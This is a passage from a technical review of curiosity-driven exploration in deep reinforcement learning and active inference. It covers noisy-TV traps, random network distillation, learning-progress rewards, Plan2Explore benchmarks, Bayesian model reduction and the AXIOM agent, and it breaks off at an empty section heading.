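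Epistemic value therefore gives an agent a reason to leave a dark room, but not always a sufficient one. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) credits expected free energy with solving the dark-room problem "elegantly", but explains the solution by saying that humans do not expect to spend long in the dark, although a bat might. Friston gave the same answer in 2012, and it depends on the agent's preferences rather than its curiosity.

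If the mouse does go to the cue, it loses interest after the first look. Sajid and colleagues simulated an agent with no preferences, which went to the cue and then either stayed there or returned to the centre. They remark that it gets bored once it has explored. Within a fixed model, epistemic value falls to zero once the agent has resolved the uncertainties the model can represent, and rises again only when the world changes in a way the model allows for. Until then, the agent's preferences determine where it goes, so a mouse will keep moving around the maze if it prefers varied surroundings and go back to the dark room if it prefers darkness.

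## Curiosity in deep reinforcement learning, 2016–2026

The maze with the cheese has so few states that a program can work out the information gain from every move. This is infeasible in a video game, because a screen has thousands of pixels, the agent hardly ever sees the same screen twice, and nobody can write down the probability of the next screen. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks learn by trial and error to collect reward. From 2016 onwards, researchers in this field trained additional networks to estimate how new or informative a situation is, and gave the agent that estimate as an intrinsic reward, often on top of the game's score.

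### Six ways to compute the reward

Counting visits is the simplest way to measure novelty. An agent that has been in a state $n$ times might get a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for going there again, but with game screens almost every count would be zero or one. Pseudo-counts (2016) get round this with a density model, which gives each screen a probability and raises it for screens like those the agent has seen. If $\rho$ is a screen's probability just before the model learns from it and $\rho'$ its probability just after, the pseudo-count is the number of earlier visits that would produce the same rise in a table of real counts:

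$$\hat{n} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

A screen whose probability rises from 0.0200 to 0.0297 counts as seen twice, even if the agent has never seen that exact screen, and gives a reward of 0.71. A screen whose probability rises from 0.2000 to 0.2079 counts as seen 20 times and gives a reward of 0.22.

VIME (2016) rewards information gain. Its world model is a Bayesian neural network, which stores a probability distribution $q(\theta)$ over its connection weights instead of a single value for each. The reward measures how much an update changes that distribution, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q_{t+1}(\theta)\,\|\,q_t(\theta)]$. VIME is the closest of the six to the ideal knowledge-seeking agents, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes methods of this kind as computationally expensive and hard to scale to images.

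The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (2017) goes back to rewarding prediction error, as Schmidhuber did in 1991, but measures the error on a summary of the screen. An inverse model looks at two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. To guess well, it has to learn features $\phi(s)$ that respond to whatever the agent can affect. A forward model predicts the next features, and its squared error is the reward:

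$$r_t = \lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

For the household robot, the features would include the position of its gripper but not the flicker of a candle. But *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that they may also omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect. For the robot, these could easily include the teenager who takes the mugs.

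Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). A target network with fixed, random weights turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen, and its squared error $\lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$ is the agent's reward. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: too few similar examples, randomness, a model that cannot represent the answer, and training that fails to find it. RND rules out the second and third, because the target is deterministic and the predictor can represent it.

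RND therefore takes little compute and is fairly reliable, but the numbers it predicts don't depend on what will happen next. The agent gets little reward for returning to a familiar screen, even if it can't predict what follows. Along with noise, RND discards errors caused by an inadequate model, which could show that the model needs a new variable.

Ensemble disagreement (2019) trains several networks to predict the next state and rewards the agent for variance among their predictions. If a coin shows +1 or −1 at random, all the networks eventually predict the average, 0, so the variance and the reward disappear even though every prediction is still wrong.

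Never Give Up (2020) multiplies two kinds of novelty. One is how different a state is from others in the current episode, such as a single game. The other is the RND error $\alpha$, which covers the agent's whole life, rescaled to average 1:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{episode}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}$$

This drive doesn't run out, because the multiplier never falls below 1 and the agent's memory of the episode starts empty every time. The agent is therefore rewarded for going through the same rooms in every new game, whether or not it learns anything there.

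### Games without a score

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, was the standard test. The player has to climb ladders, dodge skulls and fetch keys, and the first points are so far from the start that an agent acting at random may never earn any. Before RND, the best methods that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. An RND agent that never saw the score consistently found more than half, and found 21 in one run. The best agent that also used the score often found 22 and occasionally finished the level. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their experiments used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

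The agent that had no access to the score still picked up keys, because keys open doors to new rooms. Once it had handled an object many times, it had no incentive to handle it again, and its score stopped rising consistently.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the score from 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can do well in some games just by staying alive. They rewarded the agent for errors in predicting various summaries of the screen. The agent outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games when the summaries came from an inverse model, and in 70% when they came from a random network. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment.

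These agents often played well even though they weren't rewarded for winning. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because game designers use novelty to guide players through the task. In Breakout, each hit removes a brick and makes the remaining pattern less familiar, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has already seen hundreds of times. An agent that seeks novelty therefore keeps clearing bricks and avoids losing. Where novelty and points didn't go together, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than a random one, and researchers have since looked for ways to reduce curiosity when a task doesn't need it.

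### A television with a remote control

The same study demonstrated the noisy-TV problem in a 3D maze containing a television. The agent had a "remote control" that let it produce unpredictable pictures at any time. Features from an inverse model did not solve the problem. They leave out changes the agent doesn't cause, such as a candle's flicker, but they include the television picture because the agent's actions change it.

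Random network distillation (RND) and ensembles both seemed to keep agents from being distracted by noise. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) tested both in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. In a grid of four or six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. RND explored well when that action did nothing and poorly when it produced noise. The ensemble coped with this test, but it could not reliably resist a similar action in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the game screen with a random photograph.

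A noisy television can trap both RND and ensembles because its pictures are new as well as unpredictable. RND's target network gives a fixed output for every picture, but the predictor has not been trained on each new picture, and the supply is practically endless. An ensemble's members need enough data to converge on the same average, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty breaks down when the trap contains many new states.

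A curious agent can also get stuck on randomness that is already part of a game, without an added television. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives around a maze robbing banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. A curious agent with inverse-model features learned to drive in and out endlessly, dropping dynamite as it went. It could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

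### People do it too

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a similar trap for people. Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by choosing one of three discs under each. Six pictures led in order to a prize. One disc under the fourth picture led into a region of 50 pictures with no prize, where two of the three discs under each picture led to another of the 50 at random. The experimenters told participants that there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs and asked them to find a prize five times. In practice, each participant could expect to find only one of the three, whose value the experimenters had assigned at random.

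The analysis included 57 people. Those whose prize was 2 francs kept going back to the random region, and their searches got no shorter from the second round to the fifth. Getting lost does not fully explain this, because 30 of the 57 participants could afterwards correctly draw the whole path from the dead ends to the prize. Of four computer models of the choices, one with an intrinsic reward for visiting rarely visited pictures fitted better than those that rewarded information gain, rewarded surprise or had no intrinsic reward. By the last round, it predicted more than 60% of individual choices, against 33% for guessing.

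The 2-franc group had good reason to continue, since better prizes did exist. Some people who had already found the 4-franc prize also spent time in the random region, which is more telling because they had nothing better to look for. The study suggests that the human drive to explore is not a pure appetite for information, which would have faded as the region became familiar. It doesn't show that people would watch television static, because the region's 50 distinct pictures are more interesting than that. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the region to switching between channels or scrolling through social media.

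### Subtracting the noise

The aleatoric mapping agents of Mavor-Parker and colleagues predict how variable the next state will be as well as what it will be. If $\hat{\mu}$ is the predicted next state and $\hat{\Sigma}$ its predicted covariance, the reward is

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{\mu}_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \eta \,\mathrm{Tr}(\hat{\Sigma}_{t+1})$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances, and $\eta$ sets how much to subtract. For the coin that shows +1 or −1, the network learns a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so with $\eta = 1$ each toss gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0. During training, the network divides each squared error by the variance it predicted, which is the same operation as precision weighting in predictive coding.

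In Mario and Space Invaders with random photographs, this was the only method that kept exploring well. It also avoided the trap in Bank Heist, where some agents learned that the police don't chase a car that never robs a bank, and drove around the maze without robbing any. One of the five stopped exploring.

However, the method needs careful adjustment. One setting controls how readily the network attributes errors to noise. In a test on the grid of rooms, agents found 92 new states despite the television when this setting was 0.1, but 5 when it was 1, the value that worked in Mario.

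The subtraction also removes reward for errors that aren't truly random. If the robot with no variable for the lamp were an aleatoric mapping agent, it would learn to expect the errors that the glare causes, and would get no intrinsic reward, on average, for the readings that contain the evidence about the lamp.

### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Hou and colleagues return to learning progress in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, submitted to ICLR 2026. The agent periodically updates its world model on stored experience. A separate error model learns to predict the error that the previous version of the world model would make in each situation. The reward is that predicted error minus the current version's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale.

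This fixes the flaw that makes the one-step formula keep rewarding tosses of the ±1 coin, because the current model must now predict an observation it has not yet trained on. If it predicts the coin no better than the previous model, the reward averages zero.

Assuming Gaussian noise and a simplified likelihood, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call this relationship monotone, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that an observation with a larger gain gets a larger reward.

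The experiments included a car that had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, a harmless-looking extra control froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
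| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0 | 13.2 |

Noise reduced the progress reward's performance the least, but its lead over the ensemble was small compared with the variation between runs, and it came well behind without noise. Agents using it visited an average of 1,348 of the 2,176 positions in a 3D maze across three noise conditions, 7.6% more than with the next best method. A method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better without noise.

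In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent began to score within 20 million steps, while RND took at least 40 million. The agent's intrinsic reward had been fading as it exhausted the rooms it could reach, then rose sharply when it reached a new region. This shows that a drive that seems exhausted can revive when an agent can reach more of its environment. But the reward rose only after the agent had entered the region, so the new progress can't explain how it found the way in.

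### Learning how much error will remain

Curiosity-Critic, which Bhaskara and Wang published in April 2026, is designed to account for the forgetting that the 1991 rewards ignore. Ideally, the agent would be rewarded for the fall in the model's error over all the transitions it has visited, but recomputing that at every step would be far too slow. Bhaskara and Wang show that if future rewards count as much as present ones, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for learning progress and information gain. The total then depends only on the model's error on each transition when the agent visits it and at the end of training.

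The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the error that remains, and the reward is the error before the update minus the critic's estimate. It is easier to learn how hard something is to predict than to learn what will happen, so the critic can become useful long before the world model is accurate.

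The test environment was a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each cell in one half showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels on every visit, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern each time. The table gives the model's average error on the fixed patterns after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error (1991) | 7.11 |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 |
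| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND on the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

Four of the curiosity rewards did worse than no curiosity reward. The two RND agents differed only in their input, and only the one that saw pixels instead of the position was susceptible to noise. Curiosity-Critic's error was about a fifth lower than the random agent's, and it spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for the random agent.

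The critic learns the average error after an update, so once it has caught up, the reward has the same average as one-step progress. The method probably beat one-step progress because its reward is steadier and because the critic applies what it learns in one cell to similar cells. Like one-step progress, it could also keep rewarding the agent for noise. With the ±1 coin and a learning rate of a tenth, the critic would settle on 0.9 and the agent would still earn 0.1 per toss. In the grid the reward from noise was small, because the critic came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method outside this grid.

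### Planning where to be surprised

An agent can visit many states and still learn a poor model, or learn a good model that is useless for the tasks people want done. Plan2Explore (2020) addresses both problems. The agents described so far mostly get their reward after reaching a new state, which is no longer new by the time they have learned to return to it. Plan2Explore instead trains its exploration in "imagination". The world model simulates sequences of actions, an ensemble of networks predicts what follows, and the agent learns to seek states where those predictions are likely to disagree. When someone later specifies a task, a new controller learns it inside the finished model, with little or no practice in the real environment.

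In November 2026 Keller and colleagues used this recipe to compare 24 intrinsic rewards. All of them ran on DreamerV3, whose world model compresses each observation into a state and predicts how the state will change. The exploring controller practised on imagined sequences of 15 steps and received only the intrinsic reward. A separate controller learned the task but had no influence on where the agent went or what its world model learned before the test. The task score therefore measured how useful the agent's self-chosen experience was.

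The rewards fell into three families. Nine were forms of curiosity, including prediction error, RND, disagreement, learning progress and Never Give Up. Four rewarded entropy, or visiting states that are rare in the agent's past experience. The other eleven rewarded competency, the ability to bring about outcomes that reliably differ from one another. Keller and colleagues also varied how the world model learned its states. One version reconstructed the observation, and two others used only compressed summaries. Curiosity with reconstruction was strongest overall, though the best individual pairing changed from test to test.

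The agents explored for a million steps on 25 control tasks, in which simulated bodies balance, swing or walk. With many of the methods, agents then performed as well as one trained on the task from the start, even though they had never practised it. Models built while exploring with a two-legged walker could be used for both standing and running.

Craftax, a Minecraft-style survival game, was much harder. The player has to find resources and combine them, for example to make a stone pickaxe. After five million steps of exploration, the best method reached 51% of the task-trained result. Many of the entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks no longer did, while plain prediction error did well.

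The results improved when the agents could practise the task. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and its stored experience, replaced the controllers and allowed 500,000 steps of practice. The agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. However, the comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. Training on the task from the start would have been quicker for a single task, so curiosity saves time here only if one model serves several tasks.

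Keller and colleagues credit the success of Never Give Up to its memory, which tracks novelty within an episode and over a lifetime. They may be right, but during imagination the short-term memory in their version covered only the imagined sequence of at most 15 steps, so it is unlikely to have helped the agent recognize something it saw much earlier in the game. The method's record elsewhere is mixed. When Hou and colleagues built their own version for Montezuma's Revenge, it scored nothing in 50 million steps.

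More elaborate rewards often did no better than simple ones. Over nine settings, plain prediction error improved performance after practice by 17.7% of the task-trained score, compared with 12.8% for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Disagreement improved it by 19.8%, compared with 10.7% for a more complex measure of information gain. The exceptions were Never Give Up, at 23.8% compared with 20.1% for RND, and Proto-RL, an entropy method, at 25.8%.

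### Too much imagination

A world model lets an agent rehearse a task without acting. More rehearsal helped the walker. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates in imagination improved the agent's first attempt at the task but made the agent worse at learning from real practice afterwards. At 500,000 updates, the first attempt was no better than at 50,000, and later learning was much worse.

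Keller and colleagues suspect that the model is accurate for familiar situations but poor at representing the transitions needed for further progress. The controller gets better at exploiting what the model already contains and becomes too committed to it to try anything else. This differs from the noisy television problem because the agent has plenty to learn and nothing distracting it. It gets stuck because its own model makes the familiar part of the world look best.

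Exploration also left gaps on a smaller scale. In a simulated kitchen with six tasks for a robot arm, the arm succeeded at the microwave task every time using RND's model. None of the 24 rewards produced a model good enough to open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL's model succeeded at the bottom burner task, in 20% of attempts.

### Robots that learn 180 commands

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), a project at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, added language. A simulated robot with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16 × 16 pixel camera learns to obey commands such as "push red pillar left". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 commands, and the robot practised 60 of them. Whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, a voice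 named that goal, even if the robot had been given a different one.

The robot's rewards came from active inference. It received rewards for carrying out the command, for varied movement and for curiosity. Curiosity was measured as information gain, or how much the robot's beliefs about the current state changed, as when the mouse looked at the cue. The world model learned to make these changes small while the controller learned to make them large, so each drove the other's learning.

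After 60,000 rounds of training, the curious robots succeeded at 85.1% of the commands they had never practised. Robots without the curiosity reward succeeded at 41%, but reached 80.8% when they trained for twice as long. So curiosity roughly halved the training time but was not necessary for the skill. The range of commands, which the experimenters chose, mattered more to the final result. When there were only 48 possible commands, and the robots again practised a third of them, even curious robots succeeded at just 29% of the new ones.

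Midway through training, the robots also kept knocking objects over, although no task required it, according to OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*. This looks like play, and the curiosity reward is a plausible explanation, since a falling object changes the robot's beliefs more than one that stays put.

### The same network, better trained

Nearly all of these gains are in wider coverage. The robot that obeys an unfamiliar command combines a verb, a colour and a shape it already knows, and the walker's model covers more of the ways one body can move. Some gains are also in wider reach, as when an agent in Montezuma's Revenge fetches a key and gets through a door. But the level has only 24 rooms, so no reward can extend the agent's reach beyond them.

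It is harder to tell whether structure widened, because neural networks aren't given an explicit list of variables. Tinker and colleagues examined how their robot's network represented commands. Halfway through training, the arrangement of verbs still differed from one colour to another. By the end, it was much the same for every colour, so the network had come to treat verb and colour as separate dimensions. This could reasonably be called a new concept, although the network had the capacity to represent it from the start and training only found the right weights. Keller and colleagues likewise fixed the size of their networks in advance, at a nominal 12 million parameters for the control tasks and 200 million for Craftax.

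A fixed network of that size can represent a great deal, and other limits mattered first in these experiments. On many of the control tasks, the agents scored as well as agents trained on the task, so the tests left little room for improvement. Craftax contained far more to discover than the agents had used, so a bigger game would not have helped them.

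## Agents that add structure to their own models, 2017–2026

Training a neural network changes its connection weights but not its size. Since 2017, researchers in active inference have built agents whose models can gain and lose parts as they learn, such as a concept for an unfamiliar animal or a pattern of motion for a bouncing ball. These agents need a way to decide whether a new part is worth having, because extra parameters never worsen a model's fit to past data.

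### What a new variable costs

The usual criterion is model evidence, the probability that a model $m$ gives to the data $D$, averaged over its prior beliefs about its parameters $\theta$. The logarithm of this probability is minus the surprisal of the data. As de Vries (2026) shows in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, it equals accuracy minus complexity:

$$\ln p(D \mid m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid D,m)}\left[\ln p(D \mid \theta, m)\right]}_{\text{accuracy}} - \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(\theta \mid D,m)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid m)\right]}_{\text{complexity}}$$

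Accuracy measures how well the model fits the data after learning from them. Complexity measures how far the model's beliefs moved, which equals the information gain that a curious agent seeks. Model evidence can penalise this quantity without contradicting curiosity, because the two involve different comparisons. A curious agent compares actions and prefers those that will teach it most. Model evidence is used to compare models on the same data, and is higher for a model that fits them well without having to learn much.

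A standard approximation, the Bayesian information criterion, puts the cost of each extra parameter at half the logarithm of the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, three extra parameters cost

$$\tfrac{3}{2} \ln 1000 \approx 10.4 \text{ nats}$$

so a new component with three parameters stays only if it improves the fit by more than that.

The household robot's log records a missing mug on 200 of 1,000 evenings. If four people took turns to cook, for 250 evenings each, the robot might consider adding a variable for the cook. This would replace its single 20% chance of a loss with four probabilities, adding three parameters. The table shows two ways the losses might be divided among the cooks.

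| Losses under each of the four cooks | Improvement in fit (nats) | Cost (nats) | Change in log evidence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 45, 55, 60 | 3.1 | 10.4 | −7.2 |
| 25, 40, 60, 75 | 18.7 | 10.4 | +8.4 |

The robot should add the variable in the second case but not in the first.

The smaller differences in the first case may still be real. The improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the penalty for extra parameters grows only with its logarithm. If the same rates held for 4,000 evenings, the improvement would be 12.6 nats and the penalty 12.4, so adding the variable would be just justified. Selecting models by their evidence therefore allows their structure to widen as data accumulate, but it tends to rule out explanations of rare events. If a mug had vanished only once in 1,000 evenings, predicting that loss perfectly would improve the fit by just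 7.9 nats, which is less than the penalty for three extra parameters. An explanation that needed those parameters would be rejected even if it were true.

### Starting large and pruning

Bayesian model reduction applies this criterion to a model that starts out too large:

1. Begin with a full model whose prior leaves open every alternative of interest.
2. Collect data and update the model's beliefs.
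3. For each simpler model, calculate what the evidence would have been under a narrower prior, such as one that fixes a parameter at zero.
4. Adopt a simpler model if it has more evidence.

The third step is fast because it needs only the full model's beliefs before and after learning. Suppose that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely under the full model, and that the coin is fair under the simpler one. The evidence for the simpler model divided by the evidence for the full model equals the full model's probability density for a fair coin after the tosses divided by its density before them. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the density has risen from 1 to 2.7, so the evidence favours the simpler model by 2.7 to 1. After 9 heads, it has fallen to 0.11, so the evidence favours the full model by about 9 to 1. The agent doesn't have to revisit old data, as it would to calculate Schmidhuber's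 compression progress.

In 2017 Friston and colleagues used reduction to simulate sudden insight. Their agents had to discover the rule that determined which coloured ball was the correct choice. After the agents had gathered experience over many trials, reduction picked out a simpler model that explained it. Friston and colleagues compared this step to introspection or sleep. Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck (2026), in *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, modelled insight the same way in a card-sorting task and reproduced its abrupt changes in behaviour and confidence. In both cases, though, the insight consisted of discarding possibilities that the full model already contained.

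### Eight slots for eight animals

A model needs room for new concepts, so Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, gave their simulated agent spare slots. The agent looked at eight kinds of animal, each with a different combination of size (big or small), colour (grey or colourful) and body (wings or gills). Nobody told it which kind it was looking at. Its model had eight slots; a used slot predicted the features of one kind of animal, and an empty slot gave every feature roughly even odds.

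For each animal, the agent works out which slot best explains the features, then adjusts that slot's predictions towards what it saw. An empty slot gives every combination of features a probability of about 0.125. Suppose the agent knows hawks, which are big, grey and winged, and sees its first parrot, which is big, colourful and winged. If its hawk concept gives each hawk feature a 95% chance, the parrot's probability under that concept is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.045. The empty slot gives a higher probability, so the agent starts a new concept. If the hawk concept is still vague and gives each hawk feature only an 80% chance, the parrot's probability is 0.128, slightly higher than under the empty slot, and the agent treats it as an unusual hawk.

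In the simulations, one agent that knew seven of the animals left its eighth slot empty while it saw only those seven, then used the slot when hawks appeared. An agent that lacked only the sturgeon identified every animal correctly after about 50 sightings. When agents had to learn all four birds, accuracy reached at least 92.5% in six of eight runs. It was 72.5% in the other two, because the agent failed to tell two of the birds apart, such as the parrot and the hawk. Agents that began with eight empty slots averaged 81% accuracy after 2,000 sightings.

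Smith and colleagues then tested whether an agent could use reduction to work out how many kinds of animal it had seen, so that it could clear the other slots for later use. They ran 100 simulations for each number of animals.

| Kinds of animal shown | Runs in which reduction kept the right number |
|---|---|
| 7 | 56 |
| 6 | 69 |
| 5 | 80 |
| 4 | 45 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |

With three kinds of animal, reduction usually kept two, so it removed a real distinction. With two kinds, it always kept four or five. When the agent already had accurate concepts, reduction found the right number every time, which suggests that the errors came from imperfect learning rather than the criterion. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* (Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach with a hierarchical model of an agent pursuing goals.

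Smith and colleagues call their agent's learning "effective" expansion because the agent comes to use more of its slots but never gains any. They also fixed the features in advance, so an agent that can register only size, colour and body could not form a concept of a bird that differs only in its song, however many slots it had.

### Growing a model during a game

In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) built an agent from four mixture models, which describe data as sets of clusters, or components. The agent, also called AXIOM (Active eXpanding Inference with Object-centric Models), adds components while it plays video games. One mixture groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. A third contains patterns of motion, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth covers interactions, predicting which motion and reward will follow from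 an object's type and position, the nearest other object, and the agent's action.

All four mixtures grow by the same rule. For each new observation $y$, AXIOM calculates how well every existing component $c$ explains it, as an expected log probability density $\ell_c$. It adds a component if even the best falls short of a threshold,

$$\max_c \ell_c < \ln p_0(y) + \ln \alpha$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the density under an empty component and $\alpha$ is a setting that makes growth more or less likely. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a new component appears when every existing one explains the observation roughly ten times worse than an empty one would. The designers cap the mixtures at 32 objects, 32 types, 500 motions and 5,000 interactions.

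A single event can therefore create a component, even though one event in the robot's log of 1,000 evenings could not justify three parameters. AXIOM adds components freely and checks later whether they are necessary. Every 500 frames, it tries merging similar interaction components and keeps a merger if it does not worsen a bound on model evidence, calculated for predictions of reward and motion. For example, if the player has missed a ball at three places along the bottom of the screen, AXIOM may begin with three components, one for each miss, and merge them into a single rule that the player loses a point wherever a ball reaches the bottom.

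Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten simple games with plain coloured shapes, including versions of Pong and Breakout. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game from scratch. The table gives the average total score over ten runs for AXIOM, for DreamerV3, and for AXIOM without merging or without its reward for information gain.

| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no merging | AXIOM, no information reward |
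|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM beat DreamerV3 in seven games, tied in one, and did clearly worse in Cross and slightly worse in Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it was at least on par in all ten. Its large lead in games such as Gold and Hunt is impressive for a model with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. AXIOM also started with an advantage, because its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move and collide, which describes these games very well.

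Curiosity usually lowered AXIOM's score. The agent scored higher without the information reward in eight games, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road, the agent without the reward stopped trying to cross after its first few collisions and stayed where it was safe. Its score of −7 was the best of the four in that game, but it had learned almost nothing about the far side of the road.

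Merging had mixed effects. In Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely around the screen, it let AXIOM apply what it had learned in one place to others, and scores were about four times as high as without it. In Cross it made exploration worse. Without merging, each position on the road had its own component, so the far side remained unfamiliar and attractive to the agent. Merging put all safe upward moves into one familiar component, and the agent then found it more informative to run into different cars. Merging can therefore make unexplored territory look familiar, and Heins and colleagues leave open when during learning an agent should merge components.

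Heins and colleagues also changed the colours of all the objects halfway through training. AXIOM responded by adding new object types to its model, often lost points while it relearned how the objects behaved, and then recovered. The new types were unnecessary because only the colours had changed.

AXIOM comes closest of the agents here to widening its own structure, but its additions are limited. It describes each object by ten numbers, for its position, velocity, colour, shape and how long it has been out of view. New components can divide up the values of those numbers in new ways, but they cannot add an eleventh number, such as weight, if two identical-looking balls turn out to bounce differently. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions, and hope that later systems will discover their own.

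### Acting to find out which model is right

AXIOM's information reward concerns the components it already has. In December 2025 Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, added a reward for finding out which model structure is correct. Expected free energy already credits a plan with information about the current state and about the model's parameters. The new term credits it with information about the model $m$ itself:

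$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(m \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,p(m)\right]\right]$$

Suppose two possible rules remain and are equally likely. A test that will succeed under one rule and fail under the other gives the agent $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information about which rule is correct. The agent learns nothing about this from a test that has the same result under both rules, even if it has never tried that test.

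The test case was a version of the ball task from 2017. Each trial has three balls, on the left, in the centre and on the right, and each is red, green or blue. The agent can look at only one ball at a time. It chooses a colour and learns whether it was correct. The hidden rule depends on the centre ball:

- If it is green, green is correct.
- If it is red, the colour of the left ball is correct.
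- If it is blue, the colour of the right ball is correct.

The agent began with 81 candidate rules and no preference for being correct. After each observation, it used the reduction formula to update the probability of every rule, then chose its next action to gain information. Once the log odds of the leading rule against all the others passed 16 nats, it adopted that rule and began trying to be correct.

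Over 64 games, the agent took an average of 19.4 trials to find the rule, compared with 28.5 without the rewards for information about rules and parameters. Its average score, correct choices minus incorrect ones, was 150 with those rewards and 89 without them. When Friston and colleagues also removed the reward for information about the balls' colours, the agent failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games.

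The main comparison removes two rewards at once, so only a single illustrative game isolates the value of seeking information about structure. In that game, the full agent settled on the right rule at trial 18, while an agent without the new term, which rewards information about structure, was still undecided between two rules after 32 trials. Seeking information about parameters helped the second agent eliminate most of the candidate rules, but gave it no particular reason to run the tests that would separate the last two.

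A threshold of 16 nats corresponds to odds of nearly nine million to one, yet in one of the 64 games the agent adopted a wrong rule after six trials. Such mistakes would be extremely rare if the calculated odds were accurate, so the approximations probably exaggerated the evidence. Friston and colleagues suggest that, once the agent has chosen a rule, a designer can multiply the counts behind it by a large number such as 512 to suppress further novelty-seeking. The agent would then have little reason to test the rule again, so a mistake could be hard to undo.

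Before the first trial, Friston and colleagues had supplied most of the information needed to find the rule. There are 432 combinations of ball colours, gaze and choice, and each could be correct or incorrect, which allows $2^{432}$ possible rules. They first required the correct choice to match the colour of one of the balls, which left $3^{27}$ rules, or about 7.6 trillion. They then required a single ball to indicate which ball to match, which left 81. Picking one rule out of $2^{432}$ takes 432 bits and picking one out of 81 takes 6.3, so the constraints supplied nearly 426 bits and the agent found the rest.

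Some such constraints are unavoidable, since no agent could test $2^{432}$ rules one by one. A program can also generate the 81 candidates automatically, using the fact that the balls and the choices share the same three colours. But Friston and colleagues chose the kinds of symmetry the program searches for, and they point out that the agent already knew everything about the game except the rule. This partly supports the philosophical objection that such theories take the space of hypotheses as given. It also means that curiosity about structure can run out like any other kind, here after an expected total of at most 6.3 bits of information.

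### Leaner models for agents with goals

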